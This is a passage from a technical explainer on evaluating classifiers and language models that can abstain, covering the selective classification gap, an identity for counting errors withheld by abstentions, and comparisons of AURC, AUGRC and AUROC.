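Perfect ordering is a demanding standard. It sorts the answers with hindsight, whereas a real score must work from what is observable before anyone marks the answer. Rabanser and Papernot study the difference between the two, which they call the selective classification gap:

$$\Delta(c) = r(c) - r_{\text{perfect}}(c)$$

They define the gap with accuracies, which gives the same number. For ordering A, the gap is 1/6 at coverage 0.6, 1/7 at coverage 0.7 and zero elsewhere. For every ordering, it is zero at full coverage.

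Some of the gap may be impossible to remove by reordering. Suppose half of a system's cases are easy, with a 10% chance of error, and half are hard, with a 50% chance, and that nothing observable distinguishes the cases within each half. The full-coverage error rate is 0.3. The best achievable ordering, in the sense of Franc and colleagues, admits all the easy cases first. At coverage 0.7 it has admitted those and two-fifths of the hard ones, so its risk is

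$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.5}{0.7} \approx 0.214$$

At that coverage, perfect ordering would have a risk of zero, because 70% of the answers are right, and random abstention would have a risk of 0.3. Of this 0.3 gap, 0.214 would remain under the best achievable ordering, so only 0.086 is due to the score.

In their proof, Rabanser and Papernot first make this same split for the general case. With $r_{\text{best}}$ as the risk under the best achievable ordering,

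$$\Delta(c) = \underbrace{r_{\text{best}}(c) - r_{\text{perfect}}(c)}_{\text{remains under the best ordering}} + \underbrace{r(c) - r_{\text{best}}(c)}_{\text{ranking error}}$$

They then replace the part that remains with quantities that suggest possible causes, and add allowances for practical problems. The result is an upper bound with five terms:

$$\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

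- $\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted cases. A numeral too smudged for anyone to tell whether it is a 3 or an 8 contributes to this term.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ measures how far the actual classifier falls short of the best possible one on those cases, for example because it is too simple for the task.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$ is the ranking error, the extra risk from accepting the wrong cases.
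- $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ allows for the finite size of the test, and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$ covers imperfect training and differences between the training data and the test data.

The five terms don't necessarily add up to the gap. In the example with easy and hard cases, if the classifier is the best possible, $\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}$ at full coverage is 0.3 although the gap there is zero. An evaluator therefore can't use the bound to work out what share of a measured gap comes from noise. The two-part split is exact, but it requires each case's true probability of error, which is rarely known outside simulations.

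Rabanser and Papernot tested the terms by changing one condition at a time. On an artificial dataset of points forming two interlocking crescents, more overlap between the crescents worsened the curve, and a more flexible classifier brought it closer to perfect ordering. Larger networks also had smaller gaps from perfect ordering on CIFAR-100 and on a set of car photographs. To test the effect of noise in real data, they used CIFAR photographs that several people had relabelled, and found worse curves on the images with more disagreement about the label. The gap also grew when the test data differed from the training data, for example when they distorted the photographs or took tissue images for cancer detection from a different hospital.

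They also ran a small test on the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, Google's language model. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The confidence score was the probability of the answer's first token. The gap column below gives the area between the measured curve and the perfect one.

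| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Gap area | Gap area as a share of random's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 4B | MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 37% |

Rabanser and Papernot take the 12B model's smaller gaps as evidence that greater capacity reduces the gap. The last column, which is not from their paper, shows each gap as a share of the gap expected from random abstention. For answers with accuracy $a$, that expected gap has area $-a \ln a$, found by integrating the difference between the perfect curve and the flat line. At these accuracies the area is smaller for the more accurate model, so its gap would be smaller even if both models' scores were random. As a share of random's gap, the larger model's gap is about the same as the smaller model's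 on ARC-Challenge and slightly larger on MMLU. The larger model had smaller gaps mainly because it made fewer mistakes, and these figures don't show that it orders its answers better.

Question difficulty made a much greater difference. Rabanser and Papernot sorted the MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on them. For the 4B model, the gap area was 0.018 on the quarter with the most agreement and 0.316 on the quarter with the least. A random ordering has a gap area of $-a \ln a$, which never exceeds 0.368, so the ordering on the low-agreement questions was at best slightly better than random. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the difference to noise, meaning questions whose answers are inherently uncertain. But people and models may also disagree about questions that are merely hard, and a better model could answer these or recognise that it can't. So the result doesn't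 show how much of the 0.316 is unavoidable.

One way to look for avoidable ranking error is to train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network on an image classifier's internal features to predict whether each answer was wrong. If this network predicts errors better than the classifier's confidence does, the features contain information that the confidence score doesn't use. On CIFAR-10 the second network gained little over the course of training. On CIFAR-100 it gained a lot over the ordinary confidence score, with or without temperature scaling, but almost nothing over the score from five averaged networks. On the car photographs, too, the averaged networks' score was the only one it gained little over.

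Part of this advantage may come from rescaling that would leave the curve unchanged, because Rabanser and Papernot judged predictions by squared error, which improves with better calibration as well as better ordering. Their claim that the size of the advantage precisely measures the remaining ranking error is therefore too strong. A lack of advantage is also inconclusive, because a larger network or different features might have detected mistakes that this network missed.

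## How can the curve do without a verdict on each abstention?

Several benchmarks for language models judge abstentions directly, by deciding in each case whether the system should have declined. The risk–coverage curve doesn't need those decisions. An evaluator who knows how many wrong answers the system would give if it answered every question can subtract the number it actually gave to find how many its abstentions withheld.

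### Labelling each case

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled 20 datasets for *AbstentionBench*, containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions alongside answerable ones. Every question has a yes-or-no label for whether a model should abstain, and the rule for assigning it differs between datasets. For one set of medical questions, they added a copy of each question without any information about the patient and labelled the copy "should abstain". For school maths problems, they deleted everything before the final question. For a set about current events, they compared editions from October and December 2024 and applied the label to questions whose answers had changed. A model's main score is recall, the share of "should abstain" questions on which it abstains. They also report precision, the share of its abstentions that are on those questions.

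Benchmarks of over-refusal (declining harmless requests) use similar labels. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has 340 safe prompts that contain risky-sounding words, which a model should comply with, and 240 unsafe prompts, which it should refuse.

Such labels work best when the right decision is obvious. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on biological research prompts, including 15 that a model should refuse. It includes a prompt only if it is specific enough for independent reviewers to agree. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped a set of web search queries because many of the supposedly unanswerable ones were answerable. They also left out questions about counterfactual scenarios because it was unclear whether a model should decline or speculate.

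A more basic limitation is that a question usually gets the same label for every system. That works for a dosage question that omits the patient's weight, because nobody could answer it. But when the question is who won a minor chess tournament in 1962, a system should answer if it can name the winner correctly and decline otherwise, so labelling the question would require knowing which systems can do so.

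### Why one outcome is not enough

An evaluator could instead make the system answer a question it had declined and mark the answer, but one result can't show whether abstaining was reasonable. If a system knows nothing about a question with five options, a random guess will be right one time in five, and declining was still sensible in those cases. Withholding an answer that had a 95% chance of being right may have been too cautious, even if the answer turns out to be wrong.

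What matters is the probability of error when the system declined, and one outcome says little about a probability. Over many abstentions, luck tends to average out. If $m$ declined cases have error probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the expected share of wrong answers among them is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i$$

The observed share therefore estimates how risky the declined cases were as a group, even though nobody has judged any one abstention.

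### The counting identity

Finding this share takes only subtraction. If a system must answer all $n$ cases, it gives $nr_0$ wrong answers. When it may abstain, it answers $nc$ cases and gets $ncr$ of them wrong. As long as abstaining doesn't change the answers it still gives, the abstentions must have withheld the rest of the wrong answers, which number $nr_0 - ncr$. There are $n(1-c)$ abstentions, so the share that withheld a wrong answer is

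$$w = \frac{nr_0 - ncr}{n(1-c)} = \frac{r_0 - cr}{1-c}$$

This holds whenever the system declines at least one case. On a graph of generalised risk, $w$ is the slope of the straight line from the operating point to the right end of the curve.

Suppose a system faces 1,000 cases, with $r_0 = 30\%$, $c = 70\%$ and $r = 10\%$. It would get 300 cases wrong if it answered everything. It answers 700 and gets 70 of those wrong, so 230 of its 300 abstentions withheld wrong answers.

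| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Declined | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

About 77% of the abstentions withheld an error. If the system had declined 300 cases at random, the expected figure would be 30%, the same as $r_0$. The totals in the last row and last column are known once we know $r_0$ and $c$, so counting the wrong answers among the answered cases is enough to fill in the rest of the table. (The two 70s match only because the system declined exactly as many cases as it had wrong answers.)

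Rearranging the identity shows why comparing risks at matched coverage works:

$$r = \frac{r_0 - (1-c)\,w}{c}$$

When two abstention rules are applied to the same answers at the same coverage, both have the same $r_0$ and the same $c$, so the rule with the lower risk must have withheld more errors. Zhang and colleagues split risk into an answering part and an abstaining part, and $w$ is one of the two. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, $w$ averaged 59% when the confidence score was the model's probability for its own answer, and 85% when the score measured how much the meaning varied between repeated answers.

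Comparing $w$ at different coverages can mislead. If the system in the example declined 500 cases, even perfect ordering would give a $w$ of only 300/500, or 60%, which is lower than 77%, because there are only 300 wrong answers to withhold.

### What an evaluator must still judge

The identity uses verdicts on answers, including those the system would withhold, instead of verdicts on abstentions. It also requires $r_0$ to be measured on the same cases. If the evaluator in the example used a 35% error rate from a harder test, the formula would give (350 − 70)/300, or 93%, instead of 77%.

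For a system that writes free text, someone must also decide which responses are abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small language model, which matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Their definition is broad. If a user asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, the reply "Leopards don't have wings" counts as an abstention, although another evaluator might mark it as a correct answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* defines abstention differently. Its system for checking scientific claims can return "not enough information" as a verdict, which counts as an answer. Like any other verdict, it may then be withheld if its confidence is below the threshold.

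Mistakes at this step change the coverage. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 responses that an automated judge had labelled as refusals and found, by majority vote, that 136 (27%) contained a substantive answer. If 27% of the 300 apparent abstentions in the example were also answers, coverage would be 78% instead of 70%. The errors in the paper mostly affected two models that tended to write long, hedged, off-topic responses, so such mistakes can also distort comparisons between models.

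### The forced-answer pass

Finding $r_0$ is harder when a language model writes "I don't know", because there is no withheld answer to mark. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, handled this by testing each model in two passes. In the first, the model could answer or decline. In the second, they removed the option to decline from the instructions and repeated only the questions the model had declined. Together, the two passes give one answer to every question, and $r_0$ is the error rate of those answers. Pan and colleagues use these results to calculate their Refusal Index, which measures how closely a model's tendency to decline follows its tendency to be wrong.

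Repeating only the declined questions takes fewer queries than a full second run and keeps the first-pass answers unchanged. If an evaluator repeats every question, the new instructions may change some of those answers. Suppose they turned 20 of the example's 630 right answers into wrong ones. The measured $r_0$ would rise to 32%, and the identity would give (320 − 70)/300, or 83%, although the abstentions were no better than before. A full second run does let the evaluator see how much the instructions changed the answers. The evaluator can then still calculate $r_0$ from the first-pass answers, using the second pass only for the declined questions.

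The declined cases have no first-pass answers to use. A model told that it must answer may guess carelessly, or it may try harder. Careless guessing makes the abstentions look better. If all 300 forced answers in the example were wrong, $w$ would be 100% and $r_0$ would be 37%. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) raises a similar concern, that an earlier score for abstaining systems rewards bad hidden predictions. The operating point doesn't have this problem, because a risk of 10% at 70% coverage depends only on answers the system chose to give.

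Some questions don't fit the forced-answer pass because they have no correct answer to mark against. Pan and colleagues could not apply their method directly to two sets of unanswerable or inconsistent questions for this reason. An evaluator could count every definite answer to such a question as wrong, but someone would first have to decide that the question is unanswerable, and that would bring back the case-by-case label.

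### When declined cases have no outcome

A system in everyday use normally runs once, so whether an abstention can be checked depends on what happens to the declined case. When a cheque reader passes a smudged numeral to a human, the human's reading can be compared with the machine's best match. But if the user leaves after a chatbot declines a question, nobody learns what the chatbot would have answered or whether it would have been right.

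The curve then stops at the system's own coverage, and all we know about $r_0$ is that

$$cr \le r_0 \le cr + (1-c)$$

because the declined answers could all have been right or all have been wrong. In the example, this puts $r_0$ anywhere between 7% and 37%, and $w$ anywhere between 0% and 100%. So a low error rate on the answered cases can't show by itself whether the system declined the right ones.

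*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* calls the missing quantity the counterfactual score, meaning the expected score if the system could not abstain. When answers are either right or wrong, this is $1 - r_0$. The score on answered cases is a poor substitute, because it is higher than the counterfactual score if a system abstains where it performs badly. In the example, accuracy is 90% on the answered cases but 70% overall.

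Estimating $r_0$ from the answered cases alone requires assuming that the declined cases would have turned out like similar answered ones. This assumption is hard to defend if the system declines the cases that are difficult for it, and impossible to check for a type of case that it always declines. It's safer to take a random sample of the declined cases, obtain an answer to each without releasing it, and have someone mark it. If 46 of 60 such answers were wrong, the estimate of $w$ would be 77%, without calculating $r_0$ first. The difficulty with forced answers remains, but far fewer cases need marking.

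### Free and forced report in memory research

Psychologists faced the same problem with human memory. A witness may answer "I don't remember", whereas many laboratory tests require an answer to every item. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) call these conditions free report and forced report. They measure accuracy, the share of reported answers that are right, and quantity, the share of all questions answered correctly. In the terms used here, accuracy is $1 - r$ and quantity is $c(1 - r)$. Under forced report, both equal $1 - r_0$.

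In their first experiment, 71 students took a 60-question general knowledge test. About half had to recall each answer, and the others chose from five options. All the students first answered every question and rated their confidence in each answer, then retook the test with permission to skip questions. In one payment scheme, a wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, and in the other it cost ten times as much.

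| Test | Accuracy, forced | Accuracy, free (equal penalty) | Accuracy, free (tenfold penalty) | Quantity, free (equal penalty) | Quantity, free (tenfold penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.7% | 76.4% | 88.1% | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| Five options | 63.5% | 84.4% | 91.1% | 47.3% | 43.6% |

The forced column combines both payment groups. Students became more accurate when they could skip questions, and more accurate still when mistakes cost more, but they also gave fewer right answers than under forced report.

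Applying the counting identity to these averages gives the share of abstentions that withheld a wrong answer. In the recall test, students answered about 46% of the questions when they could skip, and that share was about 84%, compared with 53% if they had skipped at random. In the five-option test, it was about 64%, compared with 37% for random skipping. Part of the difference between the tests comes from lucky guesses, since, as Koriat and Goldsmith point out, a random guess among five options has a 20% chance of being right.

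Because the students answered the whole test in both phases, Koriat and Goldsmith could check whether forcing changed the answers. Only 1.1% of the answers differed between the phases, and the changes were as likely to improve an answer as to worsen it. A single confidence threshold for each student, applied to the ratings from the forced phase, accounted for 92% of the later decisions to answer or skip.

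But the forced phase may have changed how willing people were to answer in the free phase. The students with equal penalties answered 50% of the recall questions and 55% of the five-option questions. In an earlier experiment by Koriat and Goldsmith, with the same questions and payments but no forced phase beforehand, the figures were 63% and 80%. Their second experiment varied the order of the phases and found that people who did the forced phase first set a higher confidence threshold for answering, though the difference was clear only for questions designed to mislead. This suggests running the free phase first when evaluating a system, unless the system keeps nothing between runs.

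The second experiment also shows why forced accuracy alone isn't enough. Thirty students answered ordinary questions mixed with deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently say is Sydney. Koriat and Goldsmith selected a set of ordinary questions about as hard as the deceptive set, with forced accuracy of 11.2% and 11.8% respectively. When students could skip questions, accuracy rose to 63% on the ordinary set but only to 21% on the deceptive one. Coverage wasn't matched, since the averages imply that students answered a much larger share of the deceptive questions. Still, the confidence ratings also suggest that students were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on deceptive questions. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.90 for ordinary questions and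 0.26 for deceptive ones.

Koriat and Goldsmith proposed a quantity–accuracy profile, which shows quantity and accuracy at every threshold, calculated from the answers and confidence ratings in the forced phase. Dividing quantity by accuracy gives coverage, and subtracting accuracy from 1 gives risk, so the profile contains the same points as a risk–coverage curve. Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat (2014) describe the later form of the procedure, which still combines free report, forced report and confidence ratings.

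### What the totals leave out

The identity gives the number of abstentions that withheld a right answer, 70 in the example, but not which abstentions were mistakes. Marking each forced answer would identify the 70 cases, but some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. If all 300 declined questions had five options and the system knew nothing about them, guessing would produce about 60 right answers. Most of the 70 could then be luck, and the system might have had good reason to decline nearly every one.

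The totals also leave out why the system abstained. A model may decline because it is unsure, the question is unclear, or the request is harmful. If it refuses a dangerous request that it could have answered accurately, the table counts that refusal as a correct answer withheld. The identity therefore measures good judgement only when the model declines because it might be wrong. Harmful requests still need labels like those in *Beyond Over-Refusal*.

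Labels can also separate failures that a total would combine. Across the models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknowable answers, such as those about future events, to nearly zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details. A total also can't show whether mistaken abstentions are more common in one group of cases than another.

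## Which single number best summarises the curve?

The best number depends on whether it should reflect the accuracy of the answers as well as their ordering. AUROC of correctness measures only the ordering (discrimination). AURC and AUGRC, both areas under a curve, also reflect accuracy. AUGRC is usually safer for comparing systems, because a few confident errors can dominate AURC. Excess AURC and normalised AURC adjust for accuracy but remove only part of its effect.

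If two scores rank the same answers and one gives lower risk at every coverage below 1, that score is better on all five measures, so the choice of measure matters little. The measures can give conflicting results when the curves cross or the scores rank different answers.

### AURC

AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is the average risk over all coverages. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, computed it by averaging the $n$ points of the curve. With $L_k$ wrong answers among the $k$ most confident,

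$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{L_k}{k}$$

A lower area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is better. Ordering A (R R R R R W R R W W) has an AURC of 0.096, the average of its ten risks. Random scores have an expected risk of $r_0$ at every coverage, so their expected AURC is also $r_0$, which is 0.3 here.

AURC therefore depends on accuracy as well as discrimination. An AURC of about 0.05 could come from a system that is wrong 5% of the time and has random confidence scores, or from one that is wrong 30% of the time but ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

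Papers compute the area in slightly different ways. Albzour and Lam join the points with straight lines, which counts the first and last points half as much as the others and gives ordering A an area of 0.090. When scores are tied, *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, uses the risk expected if the tied cases came in random order, so the order of the dataset doesn't affect the area.

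Pooling results can also change the AURC. Albzour and Lam divided their data into five parts and tested a separately calibrated model on each. They warn that the AURC of the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the mean of the five AURCs. Each model had its own temperature, so pooling mixes confidence values that aren't directly comparable.

### Excess and normalised AURC

Geifman and colleagues wanted a measure that could compare scores across different problems. They subtracted the area that perfect ordering would give for the same answers, and called the result excess AURC. The perfect curve is zero up to coverage $1 - r_0$, so its area is

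$$\text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}} = \int_{1-r_0}^{1}\frac{c-1+r_0}{c}\,dc = r_0 + (1-r_0)\ln(1-r_0)$$

For $r_0 = 0.3$, the formula gives 0.050. Averaging the ten points of the perfect curve gives 0.065, so in a small test both areas need to be calculated the same way. In a large test the difference is negligible. On 10,000 photographs, Geifman and colleagues got 0.04802 by averaging and 0.04800 from the formula.

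Excess AURC is the area between a system's curve and the perfect one, the same area that Rabanser and Papernot measured for the Gemma models. It is zero for perfect ordering at any accuracy, but for other orderings it still depends on accuracy. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv show this in *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) with two models that give every answer the same confidence, so neither can rank its answers. The model that is right 20% of the time has an excess AURC of about 0.32, and the one that is right 80% of the time has about 0.18, which makes the more accurate model look better at ranking.

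Ding and colleagues had made the opposite complaint, that excess AURC doesn't take accuracy into account, but this is true only when the ordering is perfect.

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, proposed dividing the excess by its expected value for random scores:

$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{r_0 - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

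On this measure, perfect ordering scores 0 and random ordering scores 1 on average, whatever the accuracy. The last column of the Gemma table, which shows the gap as a share of random ordering's gap, is this measure as a percentage.

Cattelan and Silva used normalised AURC to evaluate 84 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They kept each network's answers and changed only how it computed confidence from its raw outputs. For one network, EfficientNet-V2-XL, a new confidence score reduced normalised AURC from 0.44 to 0.17. For VGG16, an older and less accurate network, the ordinary score already gave 0.18, and no alternative improved it noticeably. Since $r_0$ stayed the same for each network, any improvement in AURC came from a better ordering of the answers by confidence.

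Comparing different networks is harder. Even after Cattelan and Silva chose the best available score for each network, the more accurate networks tended to have lower normalised AURC. They conclude that better classifiers are better at predicting their own failures. This may be true, but the formula for normalised AURC could also contribute to the pattern.

Suppose half of a system's wrong answers have the lowest scores of all, and the other half are spread evenly among its right answers. The AUROC is then 0.75 at any accuracy. The two AURC measures still change:

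| Accuracy | AUROC | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.094 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.220 | 0.68 |

Normalising removes much of the effect of accuracy, but accuracy still affects scores between the fixed values of 0 and 1. So Cattelan and Silva's claim that normalising eliminates the shortcomings of excess AURC is too strong.

### AUROC of correctness

AUROC of correctness, the area under the ROC curve, is the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the scoring ranks the right answer above the wrong one, with ties counting as half. For ordering A it is 19/21, or 0.905. Higher is better, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

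Galil and colleagues found values between 0.77 and 0.88 for 523 ImageNet classifiers, with a median of 0.85. They also converted results from psychology to the same scale. People judging their own answers tend to score between 0.6 and 0.75, although on different tasks.

AUROC measures only discrimination, so it can rank two models in the opposite order to AURC. Galil and colleagues give the example of two models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. The first is right 95% of the time and always has the same confidence. The second is right only 40% of the time, but is always more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The second has a perfect AUROC of 1 and the first has 0.5, but the first has the better AURC, at 0.05 against about 0.23. (Galil and colleagues give 0.12 for the second model, but the formula for perfect ordering gives 0.23.) The second model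 suits an investor who needs only a few safe predictions, while the first suits someone who needs a prediction for every stock.

Ding and colleagues objected to AUROC because it improved when they turned a network's least confident right answers into wrong ones. Galil and colleagues reply that this is unlikely to happen with real models, since a network that changed its answer would probably change its confidence too. They also argue that the improvement is genuine. If enough answers change, the network's confidence scores perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and a user can avoid every error by abstaining.

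Cattelan and Silva point out that tuning a confidence score to improve AUROC may not give the lowest AURC, because the two measures can rank confidence scores differently even when the answers are the same.

### AUGRC

Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC, the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage. Generalised risk is the share of all cases that are released and wrong, and AUGRC is its average over all coverages. Lower is better. AUGRC is at most 1/2, and its expected value for random scores is $r_0/2$.

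AUGRC has an exact relationship with accuracy and AUROC, which follows from counting pairs. Join the points of the generalised risk curve with straight lines, starting from $(0, 0)$. A wrong answer in position $j$ then adds

$$\frac{n - j + \tfrac{1}{2}}{n^2}$$

to the area, where $n - j$ is the number of cases ranked below it. Adding this up over all $W$ wrong answers counts every pair in which a wrong answer is above a right one, and every pair of wrong answers. If $D$ is the number of pairs with a wrong answer above a right one, and no scores are tied,

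$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\left(D + \frac{W(W-1)}{2} + \frac{W}{2}\right) = \frac{D}{n^2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W}{n}\right)^2$$

Let acc be the accuracy, $1 - r_0$. There are $n^2 \cdot \text{acc} \cdot (1 - \text{acc})$ pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and a fraction $1 - \text{AUROC}$ of them are in the wrong order. This gives the identity that Traub and colleagues derive with integrals:

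$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1 - \text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{acc})^2$$

For ordering A, $D = 2$ and $W = 3$, so AUGRC is $0.02 + 0.045 = 0.065$. The first term comes from imperfect ordering, and the second would remain even if the ordering were perfect. Averaging the ten points instead of joining them with straight lines gives 0.080, because averaging adds $r_0/(2n)$ to the area.

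The identity also implies that twice the AUGRC is the probability that, for two cases drawn at random, either both answers are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. Traub and colleagues describe the AUGRC itself as this probability, but their formula gives half of it.

AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same, so it measures both accuracy and discrimination. Subtracting the second term leaves the first, which still depends on accuracy. Dividing the first term by $\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc})$ isolates discrimination, but the result is just $1 - \text{AUROC}$.

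### An ordering on which the measures disagree

Ordering C has seven right and three wrong answers, like ordering A and the earlier ordering B (R R R R R R W W R W), but one of the wrong answers is at the top:

W R R R R R R R W W

The table uses averages over the ten points, except in the row for straight lines.

| Measure | Perfect | A | B | C | Random (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.065 | 0.096 | 0.092 | 0.324 | 0.300 |
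| Excess AURC | 0 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.259 | 0.235 |
| Normalised AURC | 0 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.10 | 1 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| Average generalised risk | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.130 | 0.165 |
| AUGRC with straight lines | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.115 | 0.150 |

Ordering C is worse than random by AURC but better than random by AUROC and AUGRC, since 14 of its 21 pairs are in the correct order. It is also worse than random by excess and normalised AURC, because these only shift and rescale AURC when the orderings rank the same set of answers.

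With only ten cases, the method of calculation matters. Joining the risks with straight lines, as Albzour and Lam do, gives C an AURC of 0.288, slightly better than random. In a larger test with the same proportions, 100 wrong answers come first, then 700 right ones, then 200 wrong ones. AURC is then about 0.35 by either method, which is worse than random, while AUROC is still 0.667.

The two areas disagree because they average the same errors differently. AURC gives every coverage equal weight, so the risk when C has released one answer counts as much as when it has released all ten. AUGRC gives more weight to coverages with more answers. Across the ten rows of a table like the one for ordering A, a system releases $1 + 2 + \dots + 10 = 55$ answers, counting an answer again each time it appears. For C, 13 of these 55 are wrong, or 24%, which is better than the 30% expected at random. But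 C's ten risks average 32%, because the first few rows have very high risks and very few answers.

### How much each error counts

The error at the top of ordering C adds 1 to the first risk, 1/2 to the second, and so on down to 1/10. Its total contribution to AURC is

$$\frac{1}{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{10}\right) \approx 0.293$$

The top error accounts for 90% of C's AURC, and the other two errors together contribute only 0.031. Moving the top error down one place would reduce AURC from 0.324 to 0.224, well below the value for a random ranking.

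In general, a wrong answer in position $j$ adds $(H_n - H_{j-1})/n$ to AURC, where $H_k = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$ and $H_0 = 0$. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses this form of AURC for language models. In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derived the corresponding weight for a whole population, $-\ln(1 - q)$, where $q$ is the share of all cases whose confidence scores are no higher than that of the case being weighted.

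The weight follows from writing risk as the average of the marginal error rates $m(u)$ so far. A case that the system admits at coverage $u$ has confidence rank $1 - u$, and

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{c}\int_0^c m(u)\,du\,dc = \int_0^1 m(u)\int_u^1\frac{dc}{c}\,du = \int_0^1 m(u)\,(-\ln u)\,du$$

Generalised risk has no $1/c$, so the same steps give a weight of $1 - u$ for AUGRC.

| Coverage at which the system admits the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
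|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

AURC and AUGRC give errors almost equal weight near full coverage. Toward zero coverage, the AUGRC weight approaches 1, while the AURC weight keeps growing. The AURC weight averages exactly 1, so compared with weighting all errors equally, AURC shifts weight from unconfident errors to confident ones without changing the total.

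A single confident error can raise AURC substantially even on a large test. Ding and colleagues trained a DenseNet network that had an AURC of 0.00438 on 10,000 photographs. If the network's most confident answer were also wrong, AURC would rise by $H_{10{,}000}/10{,}000$, or about 0.00098, which is 22% of the original value. When Ding and colleagues changed the network's 100 least confident correct answers to errors, AURC rose by only about 0.00018. The one extra error on the most confident answer would add just 0.0001 to AUGRC.

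### The case against AURC

Traub and colleagues argue that an overall measure for systems that may abstain should meet five requirements:

- It should reflect both the accuracy of the answers and the quality of their ordering.
- Improving one of these while the other stays the same should improve the value.
- The part that measures ordering should have a simple meaning, based on how far the ordering is from perfect.
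- It should work with any kind of confidence score.
- It should allow other measures of error, such as a graded score for image segmentation.

They find that only AUGRC meets all five criteria. AURC fails the second and third. AUROC fails the first because it does not account for accuracy, and the last because it works only when every answer is either right or wrong.

The second requirement favours AUGRC. In their examples, Traub and colleagues measure the quality of an ordering by AUROC, and AUGRC is a function of accuracy and AUROC, so it meets the requirement almost by construction. AURC also improves with every unambiguously good change, such as correcting a wrong answer or moving a wrong answer below a right one. The dispute is over how to weigh an improvement in one part of the ordering against a loss in another.

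If a wrong answer in position $j$ swaps places with the right answer just below it, AURC falls by $1/(nj)$, while AUGRC falls by $1/n^2$ wherever the swap occurs. With ten cases, a swap between the first two positions lowers AURC by 0.1, and a swap between the last two lowers it by 0.011. Either swap lowers AUGRC by 0.01. AUGRC therefore counts the swaps needed to make the ordering perfect, which is what Traub and colleagues mean by a simple interpretation of the ordering.

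To test whether the choice matters in practice, one study ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets by both AURC and AUGRC. The top three differed between the two rankings on five of the datasets. Each method's rank was an average over 500 random resamples of the test data, and statistical tests suggested that both rankings were stable, so the differences are unlikely to come from chance in the choice of test cases.

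But a changed ranking doesn't show which ranking is better, and some changes reflect tiny differences. On the BREEDS dataset, five of the 13 scores had AUGRC values between 0.00686 and 0.00689. A score can move several places within such a group without making any practical difference to a user.

Their CIFAR-10 case is stronger evidence because the system with better accuracy and better AUROC still had worse AURC. That system used a network trained with an extra output for reserving judgement. The other averaged the outputs of repeated random runs and measured the uncertainty of the average. The first system had a worse AURC because of its few most confident errors, which were on the ambiguous or mislabelled photographs described earlier. AURC can therefore give the most weight to cases where the labels are least reliable.

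### The case for AURC

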